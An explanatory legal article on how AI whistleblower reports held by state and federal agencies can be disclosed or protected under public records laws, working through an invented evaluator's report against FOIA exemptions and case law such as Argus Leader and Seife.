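# Keeping AI whistleblower reports confidential: public records requests, agency security and leaks

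## What is in an AI whistleblower report and how it can become public

An AI whistleblower report is a warning to an authority, from someone who works for an AI company, that the company is breaking the law or creating a serious danger. It usually has documents attached. The practice is new. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts both episodes and adds that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts and the risks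 that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

Legislatures have begun to fill the gap. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains the largest AI models may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are serious events such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The report must concern either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial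 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains nearly identical employee protections and takes effect on January 1, 2027, MeriTalk reports. New York's act takes effect the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Senator Chuck Grassley's federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in August 2026.

The employee protections in these measures mainly address retaliation. But a report that reaches an official also becomes a document in a government file, and different laws govern who may read it.

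### How a report becomes a record that anyone may request

A public records law opens the records a government holds to anyone who asks, with listed exceptions. The federal version is the Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA. According to Barczewski's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2024), Congress passed it in 1966 because the earlier statute had let agencies withhold records on grounds as loose as "the public interest", with no right to challenge them in court. FOIA gives "any person" a right to request the records of federal executive agencies. That includes foreigners and corporations, so the AI company described in a report, or one of its competitors, may ask for it.

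The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions that allow but do not require an agency to withhold material, on grounds that include national security, commercial confidentiality, personal privacy and law enforcement. A requester who is refused can sue in federal court. Congress tightened the rules in 2016, and an agency may now use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. The Department of Justice explains in its guide to the act that an agency must consider releasing part of a record when it cannot release the whole.

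A private employee's report can become a government record once an agency has it. The Supreme Court held in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*, that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. To judge control, the federal appeals court in Washington considers four things: whether the author meant to keep or give up control of the document, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how far staff have read or relied on it, and how thoroughly they have integrated it into their files. All four will usually show that the agency controls a whistleblower report, because the author sent it so that officials would act on it, and investigators read it and put it in a case file. Writing "confidential" on the cover bears at most on the author's intent. An official also cannot take the report outside FOIA by keeping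 it in a private email account. Barczewski describes a 2016 case about the director of a White House science office in which the same court rejected that argument.

FOIA covers only federal agencies, but states have their own public records laws, and California's is, if anything, broader. California Government Code section 7920.530 defines public records to include any writing about the public's business that a state or local agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". Under that wording, a report can be a public record simply because an agency kept it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that California's courts presume a right of access to any record that an agency creates or maintains and that relates in any way to its business. New York's financial regulator has a similar rule. *Records available to the public* (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, 2020) opens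 all of the department's records except where another provision of law closes them.

### Four kinds of content in one invented report

The following case is invented. A safety evaluator at a large AI developer sends 20 pages to the California Attorney General and a copy to a federal agency. The pages contain:

- 2 pages on the evaluator's identity and role
- 6 pages of test results suggesting that the company broke its own published safety framework
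- 7 pages on training methods and computing figures
- 3 pages of model transcripts with hazardous detail
- 2 pages of emails naming colleagues

The opening pages identify the evaluator, but removing them would not hide who wrote the report. An employer can often work that out from the choice of tests, the dates of the runs or the distribution list on an email. The law also reduces the number of possible suspects, because its special protections apply only to covered employees. It is unclear by how much. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the definition might cover anyone with information-security duties, or only safety team members who handle catastrophic risk. The colleagues who appear in the emails also have an interest in privacy, and they did not choose to report anything.

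The seven pages on training methods and computing figures are business secrets. A records officer would normally expect to get such material from the company that owns it, which can mark the sensitive passages and object if somebody requests them. Here the evaluator submitted the pages, and the company has not marked anything and may not know that the report exists. Because the submitter does not own the information, it is also harder to apply Exemption 4, FOIA's protection for trade secrets and for confidential commercial information "obtained from a person".

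The transcripts contain hazardous information, meaning technical detail that could help someone cause serious harm. A rule about trade secrets may not cover this information, because it need not have commercial value. One of the catastrophic risks in the California act is that a model gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The most convincing proof of that danger is the help itself, so an evaluator who wants officials to take the warning seriously has a strong reason to attach it. The California Legislature closed employee reports to the public for a similar reason, saying that they may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

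The remaining six pages, the test results, are the evidence of wrongdoing and the part the public has most reason to see. A large developer in California must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only people with the test results can tell whether the company followed its published framework.

Publicity may also matter more here than in older fields of regulation, because officials have limited powers. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where no one has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The evaluator does allege a violation in the six pages, so the Attorney General could sue. But a report about a dangerous but lawful plan might lead to no action unless the public heard of it. The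 act instead offers the public an annual summary of employee reports, anonymised and aggregated, starting in January 2027. This summary could confirm that employees are reporting, but it would be unlikely to show whether a particular company ignored a particular test.

Real reports will seldom divide this neatly by page. A chart of test results may include the evaluator's initials and the size of the training run, and a hazardous transcript may be the best proof that a safeguard failed. The useful unit is therefore the segregable part, which is what an agency can release after removing the material an exemption protects. Withholding all 20 pages would keep the evidence from the public, while removing only the names would give competitors seven pages of training methods and release three pages that could help someone seeking a weapon.

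### Five ways out, and what guards each

A public records request is the lawful way to obtain a report. Any protection for the federal copy comes from the nine exemptions in section 552(b) of title 5 of the US Code. Section 22757.13(f) of California's Business and Professions Code exempts reports by covered employees from the state's Public Records Act, but it does not apply to the federal copy. If California refuses a request, a journalist or the company can send the same request to the federal agency, which must answer it under different rules.

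Officials also share reports with one another. Section 22757.13(e) lets California's Attorney General send employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The California Legislature told the sender to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but did not list risks to the reporter's identity. A report can be shared even earlier, because covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority. Under federal law, section 552(d) bars agencies from using FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, though Barczewski writes that the executive branch generally reads this as a right of the two houses and their committees, not of individual members. Each time a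 report is shared, more staff can see it and more computers store it, and the new holder is sometimes subject to a different disclosure law.

Statutes protect less against accidents and theft. An agency may release a report by mistake because someone attaches the wrong file, or draws a black box over text that a reader can still copy. The main protection against such mistakes is ordinary office practice, especially having a second person check the redactions. If that fails, the agency can seek a clawback, a court order that requires the requester to return or destroy the pages, or bars the requester from using them.

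To guard against a breach, in which an outsider gets into the system, an agency needs access limits, encryption and as few copies as possible. The California act has a need-to-know rule in section 22757.13(b)(2), but it binds the Office of Emergency Services and concerns reports about companies' internal use of their models. The California Legislature placed no matching duty on the Attorney General for employee reports. Encryption does little to stop a deliberate leak, because the official who leaks the file already has permission to open it. An agency can guard against leaks by letting few people open the file and logging who does.

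### Who receives a report, and which disclosure law applies

FOIA covers executive departments and independent regulatory agencies, so it applies to both a federal regulator and the Department of Labor. It does not apply to Congress. According to the Department of Justice's account of the case law, it also does not apply to the federal courts, state governments, law firms, private companies or nonprofit organisations. State bodies are subject to their own state's public records law. In Illinois, a covered employee may report to the emergency management agency as well as the Attorney General. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* assigns an office in the Department of Financial Services to take incident reports from developers and members of the public, and an employee could presumably use this channel.

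| Recipient | Disclosure law |
|---|---|
| State attorney general | The state's public records law (California exempts covered employee reports) |
| State emergency or financial regulator | The state's public records law (California, Illinois and New York exempt AI incident reports) |
| Federal regulator | FOIA |
| Department of Labor, for retaliation complaints | FOIA |
| Congress | None; FOIA does not apply |
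| The whistleblower's lawyer | None |
| Nonprofit organisation | None |
| Press | None |

"None" means that a member of the public cannot use a records law to force the recipient to hand over the report. The recipient may still be free to disclose it. A lawyer owes a client confidentiality, but a newspaper may print what it receives, and a congressional committee may decide to publish the report. California's act does not list journalists or nonprofits as protected recipients, so it does not protect an employee who reports to them.

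FOIA can also apply to a document that Congress sends to an agency. Barczewski explains that the agency's copy of one of Congress's own documents stays outside FOIA only if Congress clearly expressed an intention to keep control of it. Within the White House, courts have held that the Office of Science and Technology Policy is an agency under FOIA but the National Security Council is not, so FOIA could apply to one presidential adviser's copy of a report and not to another's.

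An evaluator who loses their job over the report may create another federal record by challenging the dismissal. Employees of publicly traded companies can have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their disclosure involves shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). Such claims begin with a complaint to the Department of Labor. The complaint carries the employee's name and has to describe the disclosure that led to the dismissal.

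## Answering a federal request: does Exemption 4 cover the company's secrets?

If a journalist requests the federal agency's copy of the evaluator's 20 pages, is refused, and sues, the agency must prove that an exemption covers each passage it withheld. Exemption 4 is the main candidate for the company's business information, while other exemptions deal with the evaluator's identity and the hazardous transcripts. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person. The rules on foreseeable harm and segregable parts apply to both categories.

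The journalist can influence the outcome by choosing where to sue. FOIA allows a suit in the requester's home district, the district where the records are kept, or Washington, D.C., and the courts in those places do not all interpret Exemption 4 the same way.

### Are the training methods a trade secret?

Most courts once used the definition in the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. It defines a trade secret as almost any information that a business uses and that gives the business an advantage over competitors who lack it. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided that this definition was too broad for FOIA. Its replacement, which the Department of Justice quotes in its guide to the exemption, defines a trade secret as "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a business uses to make or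 process goods for trade, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The information must also relate directly to the productive process. The Tenth Circuit, in Denver, adopted the narrower definition in 1990 because the broad one would have left the second half of Exemption 4 with nothing to cover.

The seven pages on training methods and computing figures fit even the narrow definition reasonably well. A training recipe is a process that the developer uses to make the model it sells, and working it out usually takes a lot of effort. Judges have protected similar material, such as drug formulas and aircraft blueprints. The computing figures are less certain. One federal court protected the quantity of menthol in each brand of cigarette, and the computing power that went into a particular model is also the quantity of an ingredient. Another court refused to treat the size and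 quality of an ore reserve as a trade secret, and the company's total stock of chips looks more like an ore reserve.

The six pages of test results fit the D.C. Circuit's definition of a trade secret poorly. In 2001 that court held that certain facts about airbags were not trade secrets because they described the finished product's features and performance and revealed nothing about how the manufacturer made it. A score showing how often a model helps with dangerous requests also describes performance. The test procedure might qualify, since a federal court in California treated a medical catheter's compliance testing as a trade secret in 1999. Under the Restatement's definition, even the scores might qualify, because a competitor could learn from another developer's failures.

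Calling something a trade secret helps when the source is a whistleblower, because the words "obtained from a person" and "confidential" apply only to the second half of the exemption. The officer can therefore largely avoid asking whose confidence matters. But the question can come back through a 2002 case about the blueprints of an antique aircraft, in which the Tenth Circuit wrote that documents stop being secret if their "submitter or owner" lets the government lend or release them to the public. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, a company had allowed the government to lend the information to people making repairs or replacement parts. The court protected the blueprints anyway, because the permission had since been withdrawn and the requester had not challenged the effect of the withdrawal. Read literally, "submitter or owner" would let a whistleblowing evaluator end the company's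 protection by ticking a box marked "you may publish this". Courts are unlikely to accept that reading, since the judges were evidently not thinking about a submitter who acts without the owner's permission.

### Are bad test results commercial information?

Material that is not a trade secret can still be commercial information. For a long time agencies could easily show this, because the D.C. Circuit required only that the submitter have a "commercial interest" in the records. In 1987 the court found that safety reports from a nonprofit nuclear power institute were commercial, since their release could materially affect the fortunes of its member electricity companies. An AI developer would cite that case, because a report of failed safety tests can affect its fortunes too.

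The same court has since limited the argument. In 2019 the Department of Justice announced that it would resume federal executions, using the drug pentobarbital. A watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked for records of how the Bureau of Prisons had bought the drug, and the bureau withheld anything that could identify its suppliers. A trial judge agreed with the bureau because the suppliers might lose business from bad publicity. The law professor Varadarajan, in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, describes how the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in 2023. The court held that information is commercial only if it "in and of itself" concerns the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit, so commercial damage from disclosure is not enough.

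The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, took a similar approach in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025). A news organisation had asked the Department of Labor for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex and race. The department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected. The court said that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Prices, customer lists and product descriptions meet the second test, but the workforce counts did not. Allied Universal, a security company, argued that rivals could use its number of guards to estimate how many hours of guarding it could sell. The court found the connection too weak because the reports did not include the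 guards' schedules, wages or locations.

An AI company might make Allied Universal's argument about its own computing figures. A count of chips, like a count of guards, indicates capacity without revealing what the company sells or earns. The figure for a single training run reveals more because it shows how much computing went into a particular product and roughly what it cost to make. An officer in California who wants to withhold the figures should be able to explain this difference.

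A court could decide either way on whether the six pages are commercial. Johnstone's examples of commercial information include records of a product's health and safety experience, and safety tests of a model that is on sale come close to that. If the company uses the model only internally, the link to a sale is weaker. Two 2021 rulings by a federal court in New York favour the journalist. One held that consumer complaints about Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial, although they concerned a product. The other refused to treat the design of Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the Department of Justice had not shown that it was closely connected to figures such as sales or profits. But a Washington court reached the opposite result about another company's compliance programme in 2018.

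Whether Exemption 4 covers the pages therefore depends largely on how the evaluator wrote them. A table of scores describes the product, but a paragraph explaining that the results violated the company's published safety framework, and that managers went ahead anyway, is about compliance. The officer would struggle to call that paragraph commercial because it resembles a complaint more than a product description.

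### Did the agency obtain the information "from a person"?

The evaluator meets this requirement, because a "person" can be an individual or almost any organisation except a federal agency. The information can concern somebody else's business. The D.C. Circuit settled that point for its own courts in 1980, when it held in *Board of Trade v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that the words of the exemption do not require the information to relate to the provider's affairs. The nuclear institute, for example, supplied its reports to the agency, but the relevant commercial interests were those of its members. The Fifth Circuit likewise considered an Exemption 4 argument on behalf of borrowers in 1982, although their lenders had given the loan agreements to the agency.

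Exemption 4 can still cover a company's information after officials copy it into their own documents. If an investigator interviews the evaluator and writes down details of the training process, for example, the exemption can cover those notes. A California court took that view in 2003 of power-plant information that agency staff had collected by interviewing companies' employees or representatives. But in 1999 another court refused to let an agency withhold an audit under Exemption 4, because the government had prepared the analysis itself. The exemption may therefore not cover an official finding that the company broke its framework, even if it covers the table that supports the finding.

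### What "confidential" has meant since *Argus Leader*

The Supreme Court changed the last part of the test in 2019. The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper investigating possible fraud in the food-stamp programme, asked the Department of Agriculture for the name and address of every participating shop and the amount each had redeemed in each of five years. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, the Department of Agriculture released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the redemption figures, relying partly on a statute that protects some food-stamp data. An appeals court held in 2014 that the statute did not cover the figures, which left Exemption 4 as the department's only ground for withholding them.

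At that time an agency generally had to show more than that the information was secret. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit had held in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* that information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain similar information in future, or would cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the submitter. In 1992 the court limited this test to information that businesses were required to provide. If a business had provided information voluntarily, the agency could withhold it as long as the business did not customarily make it public.

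The trial judge in the food-stamp case held a two-day trial on whether releasing the figures would cause substantial competitive harm. The witnesses included representatives of three retail chains and an officer of a grocers' association. The judge found the predicted harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. When the department decided not to appeal, the Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, intervened and appealed. It lost in the Eighth Circuit and took the case to the Supreme Court.

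Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, ruled for the grocers. FOIA does not define "confidential", so the Court consulted dictionaries from the time Congress passed the act, which defined the word as "private" or "secret" and did not mention competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* sets out the new test, under which information is confidential at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and given to the government under an assurance of privacy. The grocers met both conditions because they did not publish the figures and the Department of Agriculture had long promised to keep them private. The Court said the first condition is always necessary but did not decide whether the second is.

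Lower courts have not agreed on whether an agency must have assured a company of confidentiality before it can withhold the company's information under Exemption 4. Trial judges in Washington, D.C. have mostly treated the lack of an assurance as one factor to weigh, while other decisions assume for the sake of argument that the agency needs one. Judges accept implied assurances as well as express ones, and the Department of Justice advises agencies to consider how they have treated similar information in the past. When an agency has told submitters that it will publish what they send, courts have held that the information is not confidential.

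An agency can therefore weaken its own position through the wording of its reporting form. In 2021 a California court found that a loan application gave applicants no assurance of privacy because its references to the Privacy Act and FOIA warned them that the agency might disclose their information. The same standard notice on a whistleblower form could have the same effect. A promise to protect the employee's name also may not cover the employer's training methods. An agency that intends to rely on Exemption 4 should state on the form that it also treats business information in reports as private, as far as the law allows.

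### Does the evaluator or the company have to keep the pages private?

The Court used two phrases for the person whose secrecy counts. When discussing dictionary definitions, it asked whether "the person imparting" the information keeps it private, but in the holding it asked how the owner treats it. This made no difference in the food-stamp case, because the grocers both owned the figures and gave them to the government. In the invented case, the evaluator imparts the pages, but the company owns the information in them.

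On one reading, the evaluator's behaviour is decisive, and official guidance gives this some support. The Department of Justice treats the party imparting the information as the submitter, and the first question in its *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* is whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. An individual has no business customs to examine, but the evaluator has probably signed a confidentiality agreement and may have shown the pages only to the authorities. On those facts, the agency could still withhold them. Its case would be much weaker if the evaluator had also given copies to several journalists, because the submitter would then be freely sharing information the company was still trying to protect.

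The other reading, which is better, depends on the company's behaviour. The holding itself refers to the owner. The Court also explained the first condition by saying that information can hardly be confidential if "its owner shares it freely", and a company that restricts access to its training methods is not sharing them freely because one employee sends them to a regulator. Later decisions support this reading. In 2022 a federal court in Washington required evidence that the owners had treated the information as private and would not accept the agency's impression of how the industry viewed it. An earlier case, from 2001, concerned information that an Apache tribe had gathered and that oil and gas companies would otherwise have submitted themselves. A Colorado court held that the companies could invoke Exemption 4 but the tribe could not.

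None of these cases settles the question for whistleblowers. The lenders were parties to the loan agreements they supplied, and the nuclear institute's members were the companies whose interests were at stake. A 2021 case involved reports on a bank's compliance with money-laundering rules, which are closer in subject to an AI safety report, but the bank had given its information to an outside monitor under an agreement that the reports would stay private. An evaluator who copies internal pages has no such agreement with the company and may be breaking its instructions. An officer who relies on the company's secrecy should expect a requester to point out this difference, and should record why the company's own treatment of the information should determine whether it is confidential.

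Relying on the owner also makes the facts harder to prove. Courts look at whether the company limits internal access, marks its documents and requires confidentiality agreements, and whether the information is already public. They expect sworn statements with specific facts, and they have rejected unsworn objections as hearsay. A company employee is the obvious person to provide a sworn statement, but asking for one could reveal that a report exists. The evaluator may be able to describe the access limits firsthand, but a signed statement could put their name in the court file.

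### What counts as foreseeable harm?

Even if the pages are confidential, to withhold them the agency has to foresee that releasing them would harm an interest that Exemption 4 protects. The Second Circuit, based in New York, was the first federal appeals court to say what that interest is, in *Seife v. FDA* (Chin, 2022).

Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted records about Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys and young men. The manufacturer, Sarepta, had tested it in two mid-stage studies on the same twelve patients. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the studies, but a senior official overruled them. The agency gave Seife about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports, saying that Exemption 4 covered those parts.

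The court held that the harm required by the 2016 rule must be to "the submitter's commercial or financial interests". Chin rejected the government's argument that loss of confidentiality was harm enough, because every release of confidential information destroys its confidentiality, and the rule would then have no effect. The court also rejected Seife's argument that the agency had to show a measurable fall in the information's economic value. Sarepta met the standard with sworn statements explaining how rivals could use the reports to shorten their own research, design studies or predict the company's next steps. Chin called the dispute inside the FDA concerning, but FOIA has no exception for cases in which disclosure would serve public health, and the court ruled against Seife.

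The *Seife* rule gives a strange result if a court applies it word for word to a whistleblower's report. The evaluator submitted the report but has no commercial interest in the company's training methods. Release would harm the company, which submitted nothing. The journalist could therefore argue that the agency cannot show the required harm and must release all seven pages, however useful they would be to competitors. Part of the court's reasoning supports this argument, because Chin inferred from the words "obtained from a person" that the relevant harm is harm to whoever gave the agency the information.

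The argument should still fail. Sarepta was both submitter and owner, so the court had no reason to choose between them, and its full statement of the rule refers to information that "the person to whom it belongs" keeps private. It would also be odd to extend the exemption to information about third parties, as the D.C. Circuit did in 1980, and then ignore any harm they suffer.

The 2016 rule also allows the agency to withhold information when the law forbids disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. It applies to information that officials receive through their work, whoever supplied it. The Second Circuit did not need to decide whether any law forbade the release of Sarepta's pages.

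Trial courts have used other standards. A Washington judge held in 2019 that the agency must explain how disclosure would harm the submitter's business and so dissuade others from submitting similar information. This standard fits whistleblowers poorly, because damage to an AI company would hardly discourage its employees from reporting it, although fear of being blamed for exposed trade secrets might. In the same year, a California judge accepted loss of confidentiality as harm in itself, which the court in *Seife* later rejected. Under the California approach, an officer could withhold anything that met the definition of "confidential".

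### Embarrassment and legal liability

The company may fear that releasing the six pages of test results would reduce trust in its models or lead to lawsuits, rather than help competitors. Neither fear is a good basis for withholding them. A Washington trial court held in 2013 that news of an investigation can embarrass a company or hurt its reputation without being commercial information. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part in *Argus Leader*, wanted to keep a requirement of genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, and he wrote that embarrassment alone would not meet it. The D.C. Circuit's pentobarbital decision goes further, holding that Exemption 4 does not protect against every kind of commercial harm and specifically rejecting harm from public scrutiny as a reason to withhold.

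A company could reply that losing customers means losing money, and that Chin's phrase "commercial or financial interests" covers that loss. That argument could work in New York, but the court in *Seife* relied on what competitors could do with the study reports, and Sarepta did not win by arguing that the public would think less of its drug. The information itself must also be commercial, whatever harm its release would cause.

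These decisions do not deal directly with legal liability, but the same reasoning ought to apply. If a regulator fines the company for breaking its framework, the loss comes from the violation, not from a rival's use of a secret. The agency already has the report, so giving it to a journalist would not improve the government's evidence, though it might help investors or injured people who wanted to sue. If the company objects that release could lead to lawsuits, the officer should ask what a competitor could do with the test results.

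### The dispute over the 2019 decision

Varadarajan argues that *Argus Leader* makes it easier for companies to hide damaging facts. To withhold information under the old test, an agency usually had to show that release would put the company that submitted it at a serious competitive disadvantage. Now the decision depends largely on whether the company customarily keeps the information secret, and a company is likely to be most secretive about its failures. Varadarajan's examples of what the public might want to see include documents Boeing gave regulators before its 737 Max returned to service after two crashes, and data on deaths and injuries in Amazon's warehouses. Breyer made a similar objection in 2019. He thought that a business and the government both preferring secrecy could not be enough to justify withholding information, because people use FOIA to get information that is not already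 public.

Gorsuch answered that this was a policy argument and that the Court had to follow the ordinary meaning of the word Congress had used. In his view, judges may neither expand an exemption nor narrow it by adding conditions that the statute does not contain. He also saw a practical reason to protect business information, since companies that trust the government with their secrets may cooperate with federal programmes and supply information that officials need. In *Supreme Court Remands and Reverses Decision Against Food Marketing Institute*, the grocers' association FMI welcomed the ruling for preventing disclosures that would put businesses at a competitive disadvantage, and added that it supports FOIA.

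The argument about cooperation is weaker for a whistleblower's report than for food-stamp sales, because the AI company did not hand over the pages in exchange for a promise of confidentiality. But a developer that expected its training methods to reach competitors through employee reports could stop showing them to its safety staff, which would make dangers harder to find. That risk is a good reason to protect the seven pages but a much weaker reason to protect the six, because safety staff cannot do their jobs without seeing test results.

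Varadarajan sees the pentobarbital decision and *Seife* as ways to limit the effects of the 2019 ruling. The pentobarbital decision makes agencies show that information is commercial, and *Seife* brings back a test of harm. The pentobarbital decision is likely to be more useful to a journalist seeking safety data, because the court in *Seife* accepted the company's account of how rivals might benefit and did not require the harm to be large. One of Seife's own witnesses had described some of the results as having "small incremental value to competitors", and the court treated this as an admission that release would do harm.

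### Separating what the public can see

Courts expect an agency to explain what it withheld from each document. In a 2020 case about settlement papers involving Facebook, a judge faulted the Federal Trade Commission for not explaining, document by document, why the information was commercial. A second review can also lead to more disclosure. In the *Seife* litigation, the trial court told Sarepta to recheck its redactions, and the parties then released unredacted versions of some pages.

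Consider an invented passage from the six pages of test results:

> After a second round of training on 40,000 expert-written answers, the model gave useful help with 31 of 100 dangerous requests. Our published limit is 5. Managers approved the release the next day.

The words before the first comma describe a training method, and the officer can redact them under Exemption 4 if the company has not already published the method. The score of 31 is harder to withhold. If the model is on sale, the score may be commercial information, but the agency would need to explain how a rival could profit from it. The company has already published the limit of 5, so that number is not confidential. The last sentence describes a management decision, not the product or a sale. It might help someone identify the evaluator, but Exemption 4 does not deal with that risk.

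Redacting a few words will not always be enough. In a lawsuit over the 737 Max, a trial court let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its own comments, in part because readers could have used them to work out the manufacturer's information. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision in 2023. The same problem can arise with AI test results. If a chart plots safety scores against the computing power used in training, covering the label on the horizontal axis may not help, because the spacing of the points could still reveal the relative sizes of the training runs. The officer may have to remove the horizontal positions too and release only the scores.

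On this analysis, most of the seven pages should be withheld, but not the headings or anything the company has published. Most of the six pages should be released in Washington and California, including the scores that exceeded the limit and the evaluator's account of what managers did. The outcome in New York is less certain. The court in *Seife* considered information about developing a new drug plainly commercial, and an AI company could say the same about the tests it uses to develop a model. Its argument would be strongest for the detailed test procedures, which might have taken years to design and which a competitor could copy.

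## Protecting the reporter's identity and hazardous details under other federal exemptions

Exemption 4 does little to protect seven of the evaluator's 20 pages: the two about the evaluator, the two of emails naming colleagues and the three of hazardous transcripts. Other exemptions can cover these pages, but the most useful one applies only to law enforcement records, and the agency holding the report may not enforce any law against AI companies. How well FOIA protects the evaluator therefore depends heavily on which agency received the report.

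### Does the agency hold the report for law enforcement?

Exemption 7 covers information that an agency compiled for law enforcement purposes, but only if release would cause one of six listed harms. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the law being enforced can be civil or criminal, and since 1986 the records have not had to be investigatory. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that material gathered for another purpose qualifies if the agency compiles it for law enforcement before invoking the exemption. A whistleblower's report that spends three months in a research office can therefore qualify once an investigator adds it to a case file.

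Courts disagree about what the agency must prove. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7* lists five federal appeals courts, including those in New York and Denver, that assume any record from a law enforcement agency such as the FBI qualifies. Three others, including those in Washington and California, look for a rational connection to a violation of law, according to Department of Justice training slides. The slides also list a higher standard for agencies with both enforcement and other functions, which must show that they are enforcing a statute or regulation within their authority.

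The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws protecting investors, could meet that standard if it were investigating whether an AI company had lied to shareholders about its safety tests. An office that tests models and writes voluntary standards would struggle to meet it. The D.C. Circuit has held that records of a CIA investigation fell outside Exemption 7 because Congress gave the CIA no law enforcement powers. The office might point to the alleged breach of California's act, since the same court accepted in 1984 that an FBI investigation could concern a violation of state law, but it would still have to explain why a federal standards office was enforcing a California statute.

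### Personal privacy: Exemptions 6 and 7(C)

Any agency can use Exemption 6, which covers personnel, medical and "similar files" if releasing them would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of personal privacy. In *Department of State v. Washington Post* (1982), the Supreme Court read "similar files" broadly to include government records about a particular person, so the two pages on the evaluator's identity and role should qualify. Exemption 7(C) gives similar protection to law enforcement records and is easier to use, because the agency need only show that release "could reasonably be expected" to invade someone's privacy without justification. The AI company cannot use 7(C) for itself, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that corporations have no "personal privacy" under it.

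Both exemptions require the officer to weigh privacy against the public interest. Under *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), that interest counts only if the information would show the public how the government is doing its job. The names of the evaluator's colleagues show almost nothing about that, so the officer can usually remove them. Job titles may be harder to withhold, because a statement like "A vice president approved the release" rarely identifies anyone in a large company, though it could in a small one.

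A journalist has a better argument for disclosure if the agency appears to have suppressed the report. Courts weigh the exposure of government misconduct when they apply the privacy part of Exemption 7, as the D.C. Circuit noted in 2025, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Rudometkin v. United States*. But the journalist needs evidence of misconduct, and even then the evaluator's name would add little, because the date the report arrived and the agency's response would show whether officials ignored it.

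### Confidential sources: Exemption 7(D)

Under Exemption 7(D), if the evaluator is a confidential source and the report is a law enforcement record, the agency may withhold anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal the evaluator's identity, without weighing the public interest in disclosure. The evaluator does not have to be a paid informant. The Department of Justice cites cases protecting people who sent in unsolicited allegations and employees who gave information about their employers.

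The source must have had a promise of confidentiality, either express or implied. An express promise is safer because courts consistently uphold one that the agency can prove. Judges have accepted a note on the document reading "protect identity", a statement from the official who made the promise, and evidence of an established agency practice. They have rejected vague recollections, and in 2002 the Fifth Circuit refused to rely on a declaration that workplace safety inspectors had assured witnesses of confidentiality as standard procedure. An agency that takes AI reports should therefore put the promise on its form, and staff who take reports by telephone should record who made the promise and when.

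The promise of confidentiality need not be absolute. In *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a source is confidential if both sides understood that the agency would disclose the communication only as far as law enforcement required. An agency can therefore warn the evaluator on its form that the case might reach court and still keep the exemption.

*Landano* also made implied promises harder to prove. The FBI had wanted courts to presume that all its sources were confidential, but the justices told courts to look at the circumstances, such as the nature of the crime and the source's relation to it. Many successful cases since then have involved violence, so they are a poor match for an AI company. But the danger does not have to be physical, and the Second Circuit has recognised demotion, workplace harassment and job loss as retaliation. In 1995 it inferred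 a promise of confidentiality to someone who sent an unsolicited, anonymous letter to the Department of Health and Human Services. It cited the seriousness of the allegations, the writer's apparent closeness to the person accused, the risk of retaliation and the choice to write anonymously. An evaluator who reports a serious danger from inside the company could rely on the first three of those factors.

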